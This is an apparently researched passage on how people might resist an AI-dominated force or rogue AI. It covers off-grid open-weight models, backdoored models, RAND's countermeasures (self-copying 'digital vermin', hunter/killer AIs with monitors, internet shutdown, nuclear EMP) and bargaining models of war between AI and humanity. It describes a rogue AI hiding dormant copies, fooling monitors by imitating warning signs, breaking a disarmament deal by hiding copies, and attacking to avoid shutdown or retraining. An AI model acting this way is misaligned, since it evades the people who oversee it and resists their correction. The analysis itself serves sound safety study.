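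Jamming would therefore do less against an AI-dominated force, which doesn't need a pilot for every drone. It could still interfere with satellite navigation or with messages between drones. However, the enemy can locate a jammer by its signal.

Interceptor drones destroy other drones by ramming them or exploding nearby. In 2025 Ukraine began using large numbers of them against Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia now builds. According to press reports, an interceptor costs roughly $2,000 to $5,000 and a Shahed roughly $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot missile, which can also shoot down a Shahed, costs about $4 million.

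Each kill costs more than the price of one interceptor, because some miss. If one in three hit, a kill with $3,000 interceptors would cost $9,000, plus radar and crews. That would still be less than the price of the Shahed, but outsiders can't reliably check the hit rate. Russia responded by flying Shaheds higher and introducing jet-powered versions that are too fast for most cheap interceptors.

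Guerrillas would benefit less from interceptors. Many of the small drones that hunt soldiers at the front cost only several hundred dollars, so an interceptor could cost more than its target. A hidden group would also lack Ukraine's radar and factories. Nets are a simpler defence, and both armies have hung them over important roads. They can stop a small drone however it is guided, but they show the enemy which roads are important.

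### What an off-grid group could run

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters people can download and run on their own hardware. Once a group has the files, it can use the model without an internet connection, so the model keeps working during a network shutdown and nobody else sees the group's questions.

A model's size largely determines what hardware it needs. If each parameter takes half a byte, 20 billion parameters fill 10 gigabytes of memory and a trillion fill 500. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model of about 20 billion parameters that can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as a good laptop. A larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and needs several such chips.

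A group living off-grid would also have to generate the power. The table gives rough estimates for 400-watt solar panels that receive the equivalent of four and a half hours of full sun a day, and ignores battery losses.

| Equipment | Power in use | Panels for 4 hours' use a day | Panels for continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 60 watts | 1 | 1 |
| Computer with a top gaming graphics card | 800 watts | 2 | 11 |
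| Server with eight H100 chips | 10,000 watts | 23 | 134 |

The laptop would be fairly easy to hide. Running the server continuously would take solar panels covering about the area of a tennis court, which could be as conspicuous from the air as the Lykovs' garden. The server would also give off as much heat as several electric heaters.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. On its capabilities index, the gap was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models lag further in cyber skills, by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A forum post, *how far behind are open models*, argues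 that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

These comparisons mostly concern the largest open models, which an off-grid group would struggle to power. Epoch's researchers estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best systems of 6 to 12 months earlier. A year-old model might still be good enough to translate a message, explain how to repair a pump or suggest a diagnosis for a patient. Its age would matter more in a direct contest with a newer AI. A group that could no longer download new models would fall further behind every month.

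### The stronger side's advantages

The gap in computing power would be much larger than the gap between models. If the enemy trained its main AI system on 100,000 chips for 90 days, a group with eight similar chips would need about 154 years to do 5 per cent as much computing, which is roughly the share that some of the Go attacks needed. A weakness that needed only 0.13 per cent, as KataGo's early passing did, would still take the group four years to exploit. Nobody knows whether the proportions found in Go apply to other systems.

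Insurgents might do better to attack the software in individual machines. A small drone can carry only a little computing equipment, so its detector has to be small, and small detectors take fewer resources to study. The patch in the car experiment fooled a detector of this kind. The drone could send its images to a larger system for checking, but only while it had a working connection.

How much retraining hurts insurgents depends on how quickly they can find new weaknesses. If the enemy closed each weakness a week after its first use, and insurgents needed 90 days to find another, they would have a working trick only about 7 per cent of the time. That might be enough for a single planned raid, but it wouldn't protect people who had to avoid drones every day. Machines that rarely connect to a network would take longer to update, and so stay vulnerable for longer.

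The stronger side can also look for its own weaknesses before its opponents do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a specialised AI to attack its other models, then used it to make GPT-5.6 harder to manipulate. The training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. The paper says the problem remains far from solved. Even so, the side that owns the data centres may have the most powerful specialised attackers.

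Insurgents would also have to trust the model they had downloaded. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. A group could check that its copy matched the file the developer published, but this wouldn't show that the developer's version had no backdoor. Without a connection, a compromised model couldn't report the group's location, but it could still give dangerous medical advice or fail to recognise one type of drone. A model from before the conflict would be less likely to contain an enemy backdoor, though it would also be less capable. Comparing the answers of models from different developers might expose some backdoors, unless the developers had all trained on the same poisoned web pages.

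## Stopping a rogue AI with other AI, a network shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse

Governments could build far larger counter-AI systems than any hidden group could, and could also attack the networks and electronics that a rogue AI runs on. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three such options: releasing specialised AI tools, shutting down the internet, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground.

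Vermeer chose these options because each might reach the whole world, and because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, threatens a catastrophe, and can keep running without human maintainers. He told Vox that people suggest "wild options" for stopping such an AI as though they were viable. In his paper, he considers what would have to be true for each option to work, but does no experiments.

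### Digital vermin

Digital vermin are programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for a rogue AI on the same machines. Vermeer credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. Criminals already do something similar when they infect computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the vermin's calculations would be useless. The attraction is that vermin wouldn't need to detect the rogue AI to hinder it.

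In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, accidentally showed that a self-copying program can disable thousands of computers. His program spread to roughly a tenth of the computers on the internet. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and was meant to stop if so. But Morris expected administrators to fake the presence of a copy to keep the program out, so he made it ignore the check one time in seven. Computers filled up with copies and slowed to a halt.

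Vermin would have to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could, because a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would already have shown that software can do this. But the rogue AI might have closed the security holes it used. The vermin would also have to change fast enough to survive its attempts to delete them, and a capable enough AI might wipe them out anyway.

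Ideally, people could switch the vermin off afterwards. Vermeer treats an off switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it. An outsider stopped ordinary malware in a similar way in 2017, when the British researcher Marcus Hutchins halted the WannaCry attack by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. A switch that needs a secret key is safer. In 2023 somebody shut down Mozi, a network of hijacked devices, using a command signed with its makers' key.

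Vermin that evolved might lose their off switch, since evolution would favour whatever spread best. They would also take processing power from hospitals and water companies, which might suffer more than a rogue AI with well-defended data centres of its own. Vermin therefore make most sense against an AI that runs on other people's machines.

### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. People have already released much simpler programs of this kind. In the early 1970s, a program called Reaper moved across ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and deleted copies of an experimental program called Creeper. In 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, which broke into Windows computers, deleted a worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Blaster had used. Welchia searched for new computers so aggressively that it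 disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004.

Unlike Blaster, which couldn't respond to Welchia, a rogue AI could fight back. Vermeer argues that the hunter would therefore have to break into computers and stay there, beat an adaptable opponent that has a lot of computing power, and remain under human control or share human aims.

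He suspects that no hunter could both win and stay under control. If it needs permission for each step and can't copy or rewrite itself, it may lose to a rogue AI without those limits. If people remove the limits, they release a second AI with much the same skills as the rogue AI and may not be able to recall it. They could assign another AI to keep the hunter within bounds, but this supervision might also make the hunter too weak to win. Gruetzemacher likewise expects an effective hunter to need as much freedom as the rogue AI.

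Some limits would slow the hunter more than others. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each deletion and the number of rogue copies doubles every five minutes, one copy becomes four before the hunter can delete it. An expiry date like Welchia's or a short list of systems that the hunter must never touch would hardly slow it. People could also approve a type of action in advance, such as deleting one known program from one company's servers. The hunter could then act at full speed within that permission, but the rogue AI could escape by changing its form or moving elsewhere.

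A monitoring program could destroy a hunter that began to behave strangely. The monitor would be safer if it ran separately from the hunter, because the rogue AI would then have to compromise both. But a cautious monitor would sometimes destroy a hunter that was working properly, and a clever rogue AI might learn to imitate the warning signs to get the monitors to destroy the hunters.

Vermeer also suggests that the hunter could have an advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from scattered devices and overcome the defences of each one. If ability depends mostly on computing power, this advantage might outweigh the limits that keep the hunter under control.

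The attacks on KataGo show that the side with more computing power can still lose, but they also suggest that a government could use its resources to practise against a copy of the rogue AI. KataGo's attackers won after unlimited practice against a frozen copy of it. If the rogue AI had escaped from a company, the company would probably still have the original, and the hunter AI could practise on that. The hunter might learn to recognise the rogue AI's habits, or find inputs that made it malfunction. Finding such inputs usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and a defender who met an unfamiliar AI on a hacked server might get only a few. The practice would become less useful as the rogue AI changed itself.

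A rogue AI that had to scavenge for chips would also find it hard to train a better successor. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, which few places have. The AI could more easily find enough chips to run the model it already had.

The hunter AI would lose much of its advantage if the rogue AI didn't have to scavenge for hardware. In Karnofsky's account, AI systems earn money and rent hardware, perhaps in the same data centres as everyone else. A corrupt government might also shelter the AI's servers for a fee, as militias in Myanmar protect online scam centres. If an AI already governed, the people building the hunter would have to scavenge for hardware themselves, because the AI would own the data centres.

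### Removing the last copies

In Vermeer's example of a layered defence, governments release the AI tools first, then shut down networks to limit the rogue AI's remaining copies. Gruetzemacher would instead start by cutting off the networks, computers and, if necessary, power that the rogue AI depends on, because a hunter can't do this quickly enough. The hunter would then clean up.

If defenders release hunter AIs before shutting down the network, the rogue AI can keep spreading while they search for it. Shutting the network down first stops the hunters from travelling over it too, so people have to carry them from machine to machine. If 10,000 technicians each needed 20 minutes to check a computer, they could check a million servers in about 33 working hours each, but a billion phones and home computers would take them almost 17 years.

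Shutting down the network first would make the hunter AI easier to control. If the rogue AI can't copy itself, people have time to approve each deletion, so the hunter might not need as much freedom as Gruetzemacher expects. This depends on how well the shutdown prevents copying.

Whoever hunts a rogue AI would have to find nearly all of it, including any dormant copies. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its parameters among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once the authorities relax. The restarted AI might run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

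Suppose there are 100,000 copies and the hunter has a 99.99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would miss ten on average, and its chance of finding them all would be about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, its chance of missing each copy could be no more than about one in ten million. A copy split among several devices would be easier to destroy, because losing one piece might ruin it if the AI had stored no spares.

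The surest solution would be to leave the networks off, or to replace both the networks and the computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. A hidden AI would probably stay quiet, and the shutdown would become harder to justify as weeks passed without an attack. Governments might instead accept that a few copies had survived and keep hunting them, as police do with criminal networks of hacked computers. This would work only as long as the AI didn't improve faster than its hunters.

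### Relying on one AI to defeat another

In a scenario exercise in Washington, AI researchers and former officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. They spent months shutting down AI around the world and unplugging the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it. At the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

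One game decided by its players' judgement is weak evidence about who would win, but it shows that two sensible policies conflict. People who can't tell which AI systems are safe have good reason to switch them all off, but they have to leave at least one powerful system running, and trust it, if they want to use AI to hunt down the rogue one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a more hopeful view, the "strategy-stealing assumption". If a rogue AI can use a strategy to gain power, an AI that serves people should be able to use it too, so the side that starts with more resources should usually keep its lead. People own nearly all the world's computers, factories and money, so they would start far ahead.

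To copy every strategy a rogue AI might use, however, the AI on the human side would need the same freedom to act and to build better successors. People would be handing the war to systems whose decisions they couldn't follow, and they would have to trust every successor too. The defending AI would also have to spare hospitals and power stations, which a rogue AI could threaten or destroy. And if nobody could prove that the last copy of the rogue AI was gone, someone could always argue for building a more powerful AI to hunt for it.

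How much power people would have to hand over to a hunter AI depends on how capable the rogue AI is. If the rogue is weaker than the best systems under human control, a restricted hunter with large data centres might be enough. If it is far ahead of them, any hunter that could beat it would probably be beyond human control too. The best time to use a hunter is therefore soon after an escape, so somebody has to build it beforehand. But a hunter kept ready is also a cyberweapon that someone could steal or use against political opponents.

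### Shutting down the internet

A network shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Networks constantly tell one another which internet addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these providers are outside the United States, and other networks might automatically reverse the change.
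- The system that translates web addresses into numbers depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of them are based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a rogue AI could store the numbers and use them directly.
- Governments could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables that link continents. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private cables and smaller exchanges.

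Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect the entire internet in time. Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though the AI would probably go on spreading. If a partial shutdown slowed the internet, it would be much harder for the AI to spread, but existing copies could still work together almost as easily. A trillion-parameter model that fills 500 gigabytes takes about 11 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second and about 46 days at 1 megabit per second, while a short order to an existing copy takes a fraction of a second at either speed.

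Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise the search without the internet. Banks, traffic systems, emergency services and the controls of power and water supplies also depend on the internet, so a long shutdown could kill people.

### Using an electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronics below. Vermeer considers a nuclear pulse only as a last resort.

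The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That would produce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which can permanently damage small components. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, reducing the voltage in the same antenna to about 50. Data centres may have much of this protection, so the pulse could be weakest where many of the AI's best chips are. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

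Covering a large area would also take many explosions. The weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest pulse on the ground. At that height, its effects could extend over more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would need pauses between explosions to recover, and nobody knows how long those would have to be.

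The pulse would be more likely to cripple the power grid. This could cut off electricity to the AI, but it would also cut it off to hospitals, water pumps and people trying to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover first. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks a worldwide pulse may be extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success. If a government knew where the AI was running, it could cut the power there and avoid most of these dangers. A pulse would be worth considering only if the government didn't know where the AI was, and the pulse would then have to damage an enormous area.

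### What off-grid groups would keep

A network shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse would also disarm people who depend on electronics. Neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher examines people living off-grid, but their findings suggest what such people might still have afterward.

A network shutdown would hurt a self-sufficient group least. The group could still run an open-weight model on a laptop, draw water from a well and grow vegetables. It would lose news, software updates and any online contact with other groups, but if it had been hiding from the AI, it might already have been avoiding the internet.

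An electromagnetic pulse does more harm to devices with long wires attached, and the damage also depends on whether a device is switched on and how well it is shielded. An unplugged laptop in a metal cabinet would be more likely to survive than a computer connected to the mains. A solar installation with long cables would be more vulnerable, so a group might keep its laptop but lose the means to charge it. The AI's spare drones would also be protected if they were switched off in a steel warehouse.

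Off-grid households might cope better than most people at first, but the effects would soon reach them too. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital systems could cause severe shortages, and that losing power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Hungry people would leave the cities to look for farms. Insurgents hiding in cities would lose the crowds that concealed them, and those who depend on gifts of food might find that nobody had any to spare.

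Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power that could survive such a shutdown. Leaders would be more willing to order one if they knew most people would live through it, and an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected them to order a shutdown. Other proposals would make machines easier to stop. Robots would switch off unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission to run, and power stations would have physical switches that no software could override.

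*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop a criminal, a rogue state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. This seems right for a better-protected water supply, but less convincing for robots that need permission to run, because a ruler who controlled the permissions would also control the robots. Such a system could help people stop a rogue AI without protecting those resisting a dictator.

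### What insurgents could do without a government

Most of these options need a government that still works and controls large resources. The table compares what a government and a small insurgent group could plausibly do.

| Option | A government | A small insurgent group |
|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | Develop them in advance and release them worldwide | Perhaps release something cruder, with little control over where it spread |
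| Hunter/killer AI | Give it data centres and a copy of the rogue AI to practise on | Check its own computers for known copies |
| Network shutdown | Disrupt major exchanges, with other countries' help | Cut a few local connections |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Use nuclear weapons, if it has them | Nothing on this scale |

Vermin are the easiest of these for a small group to use, since Morris released his worm without an army or a data centre. But computers in 1988 had few defences, and an AI-dominated force would probably have already fixed the security flaws that a small group knew about. A crude program might do more harm to civilians' computers than to the enemy's.

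A human ruler would use most of these tools against insurgents. The ruler could send hunter AIs to search the insurgents' computers for AI models, or shut down the networks they used to organise.

If an AI already governed everywhere, governments would presumably have either tried these options and failed or never used them. Insurgents would then have to attack the AI's power and equipment directly, with help from the technicians it still needed.

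Insurgents would have a better chance if a free country survived somewhere. That country could build an AI in its own data centres to hunt the rogue one, and insurgents could carry the hunter to machines it couldn't reach over a network. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a partial precedent. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not connected to the internet, and it apparently got in on a portable drive. It later spread to computers in other countries that its makers had not meant to attack.

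## Whether the two sides could reach a settlement

If neither side can get rid of the other without heavy losses, both might do better to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to do this. Both sides know before a war starts that it will destroy things they value, so they could agree on the division they expect it to produce and avoid those losses. The hope of gaining from war is not enough to explain why they fight, because some deal should offer both of them more.

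### The range of possible deals

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In a war between an AI and people, let *p* be the AI's chance of winning everything, and let c_AI and c_H be what the war would cost the AI and the people, as shares of the prize. The AI can expect p − c_AI from fighting, and people can expect 1 − p − c_H. Both therefore prefer a deal to war if it gives the AI a share *x* such that:

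p − c_AI < x < p + c_H

If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and losses from war would equal 5 per cent of the prize for the AI and 2 per cent for people, the AI would accept any share above 85 per cent. People would accept any share above 8 per cent, so a settlement could leave them with between 8 and 15 per cent.

Suppose an insurgency raises the AI's losses from fighting to 15 per cent. The AI would settle for as little as 75 per cent, so people could keep up to 25 per cent, even though their chance of winning is still 10 per cent. Insurgents who wore down a stronger army's political will gained concessions in a similar way.

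In the model, the AI would rather concede the full 25 per cent than fight, but people wouldn't necessarily get that much. If insurgency raised their own losses from 2 to 6 per cent, they would accept as little as 4 per cent. If it raised their losses above 10 per cent, they would do better to surrender for nothing, and an AI that knew this could ignore their threats. A threat to keep fighting is therefore most believable from people who would lose little by resisting. The threat must also be of future damage, because peace can't restore what the AI has already lost.

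Fearon assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. The second assumption might fail if an AI insisted on complete control because any free human could one day threaten it. Fearon doubts that disputes are often indivisible, because the sides can add money or other concessions, or even draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible disputes are problems of trust. If an AI and people drew lots for control of the power grid, each side would have to trust the other to give up the grid after losing.

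### Promises that a growing AI could not make

A side that is gaining strength may be unable to make a credible promise. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 90 to 99 per cent, and it would still lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the prize by fighting. It would then accept no less than 94 per cent, so people could keep at most 6 per cent. They might get nothing, because by fighting they would lose the equivalent of 2 per cent of the prize for a 1 per cent chance of winning it. The AI could sincerely promise them 15 per cent today, but nobody could make it keep that promise later.

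Whether people should fight now depends partly on how quickly power shifts to the AI, because a slow shift gives the AI time to make early concessions that can leave people better off than war would. Suppose each of the next 100 years matters equally to both sides, and fighting now would give people an expected 8 per cent of the total value and the AI 85 per cent. If power shifts after one year, a deal that gives people everything for that year and 6 per cent afterwards is worth only about 6.9 per cent to them, which is less than they expect from war. If the shift takes ten years, a deal that gives them 30 per cent until then and 6 per cent afterwards is worth 8.4 per cent. The AI would get the other 91.6 per cent, so both sides would do better than by fighting.

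In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. But the 8 per cent that people could expect from fighting is an average, based on a 10 per cent chance of winning everything and a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Most people would probably take a guaranteed 6 per cent instead, so the case for fighting early is weaker than these numbers imply.

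Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. For example, an AI could leave chip factories or power stations under human control. This would be more convincing than a promise, as long as the AI couldn't easily seize them.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out far stronger systems, which could fight people with almost no losses, and compares them to humans stepping on ant-hills. He argues that peace between humans has relied on good information, fairly stable power and shared limits, and that all three would be scarce between humans and AI. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war but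 doesn't put a number on it.

Poor information could prevent a settlement. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions. If the AI estimates its chance of winning at 95 per cent and people estimate theirs at 20 per cent, the AI will demand at least 90 per cent of the prize and people at least 18 per cent. These demands total 108 per cent, so no deal can satisfy both.

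Uncertainty alone doesn't have to make the two sides disagree about their chances, because both could be equally unsure. Goldstein argues that they may still disagree, because AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who expect AI to remain docile will overrate their own chances. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

A side may also struggle to reveal its true strength even when it wants to. Fearon notes that before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim, and revealing Japan's plans would have made the plans less likely to work. Insurgents would have a similar problem, since much of their strength depends on the enemy not knowing who or where they are. They could demonstrate their strength by attacking, but not by showing the AI their camps. As the attacks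 succeeded or failed, the two sides' estimates of their relative strength should move closer together. Poor information therefore better explains why a war might start than why it would last for decades.

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining strength as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI speeds up AI research. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or negotiate. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a gain. Some of the most obvious subjects for a deal would also change the balance of power, because an AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch.

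These shifts may not be so sudden, and may not cause a war by themselves. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in AI ability come from the way researchers score tests. Fearon thinks that fear of a rising rival usually causes war only in combination with something else. Also, by the time people are insurgents, most of the shift in power has already happened, and an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning can gain only another ten percentage points. The pressure to strike first would be greatest earlier, while governments still had a good chance of winning.

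Enemies may benefit from agreeing to limit a war. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued that enemies settle on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein thinks these limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

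An AI would still have valuable things to protect, so people could offer to spare its power stations if it spared their water supply. Fearon calls it farfetched that two states would fail to solve a pure coordination problem like this, since they could talk. Insurgents who hid among civilians would make the problem harder, because a promise to spare civilians would also protect fighters. Goldstein uses the lack of agreed limits mainly to explain why a war would escalate, so it adds less to the case that one would begin.

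*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. So even if all of Goldstein's premises are true, a given dispute could still end peacefully.

### Remedies, and who could sign

Goldstein's remedies follow from his premises. Better tests and war games would help both sides estimate their strength. A cap on AI capabilities, and on the use of AI to improve AI, would slow the shift in power. People could create shared limits by separating civilian AI systems from military ones or giving AI a territory of its own, such as Antarctica. They could also publish "price lists" that match each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests trading more with AI systems and including them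 in democratic institutions.

Some of these remedies have serious drawbacks. A territory for AI would give it a border to defend, but would also be the safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks AI systems would need to defeat humanity. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they struggle to act together. But then, as in a human movement split into independent cells, none of them could promise peace on behalf of the others.

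Civil wars are harder to settle than wars between states. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 1997 that negotiations had ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. She argued that this is because rebels usually have to give up their weapons as part of the deal, after which nothing stops the government from breaking it. She found that settlements did much better when an outside power guaranteed them. A foreign state might do this for people resisting a human ruler, but if an AI governed everywhere, there would be no outside power to do it. A rogue AI that agreed to disarm could itself break the deal by handing over most of its copies and hiding the rest.

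### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using ordinary law to make cooperation between humans and AI more reliable. They begin with a situation in which the law treats AI systems only as property. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and an attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

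| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening an AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

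A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right, an AI gets a payoff of 1,500 from obeying while people get 3,500 from exploiting its work. The AI would then rather obey than fight, since fighting would get it 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be stable. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People might also withdraw the right later.

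Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that broke it might leave nobody to sue. But courts could enforce smaller deals, such as one in which people give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trades.

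In the table above, a surprise attack would remain tempting unless trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade could therefore make peace stable if both sides already expected it to hold, but it couldn't create that expectation.

Fearon uses two gunslingers to show why trade matters. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and would next prefer to live in peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, because a single betrayal can end the game for good. If they were also valuable customers of each other, each would have a reason to want the other alive.

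A settlement based on trade depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even if AI outperformed them at everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on some tasks. But that work might not pay enough to live on. For example, an AI might offer a farm worker less than the AI could earn by covering the farm with solar panels. Property rights would also let AI systems grow richer, and perhaps stronger, with every trade.

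The proposal is better suited to preventing a war than to ending one. It needs courts that neither side controls, and Salib and Goldstein intend it for AI systems that would face real risks in a war with humanity. If an AI already governed, people would be the ones who needed rights, and the AI could withdraw them. Contracts also usually require names, records and payments, so people living off-grid would have to become easier to trace to benefit.

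### Leaving harmless people alone

An AI could also leave people alone without making a deal with them. In Fearon's model, each side compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would gain by winning. If the AI has little to gain, war may not be worthwhile even if its losses would be small. This gives some support to the idea that an AI might not bother to hunt people in remote places, which has been raised in the debate over whether anyone would survive an AI takeover.

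Suppose that finding everyone in a forest would cost an AI $100 million and that the land is worth $5 million to it. If the people there are harmless, the AI would do better financially to leave them alone. But if they learn how to destroy equipment worth $1 billion, it would expect to save money by hunting them before any attack, as long as it thought the chance of one was above 9.5 per cent.

The people in the forest would now be the rising power, and the AI would have the same motive to strike first that Israel had when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The people could promise never to use their new weapons, but the AI would have no way to check what they were building. If they let it inspect their camps, the promise would be more believable, but the AI would also learn where to attack them.

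A stronger off-grid movement might instead be safe because it could reliably do great damage if attacked, which might deter an AI. Similarly, soldiers in some First World War trenches avoided shooting at the men opposite, who did the same, because each side could retaliate. Commanders broke many of these informal truces by ordering raids. Before the movement could deter an AI, it would go through a period when it was dangerous enough to be worth attacking but too weak to deter an attack. It would have to get through this period without the AI noticing.

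Reputation could also make an AI less tolerant. Fearon observes that strong states sometimes accept heavy losses in war so that others won't think them weak, and that small groups such as the Chechens may fight losing wars to show they are hard to subdue. An AI facing hundreds of bands might use far more resources hunting down one attacker than it lost in the attack, as a warning to the rest. If it couldn't tell the attackers from their neighbours, it might clear the whole forest. Peaceful bands would then have a strong reason to inform on anyone preparing to fight.

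The AI could also stop tolerating the people even if their behaviour did not change. If cheaper drones cut the cost of the search from $100 million to $4 million, the AI would gain by clearing the forest for the land alone.
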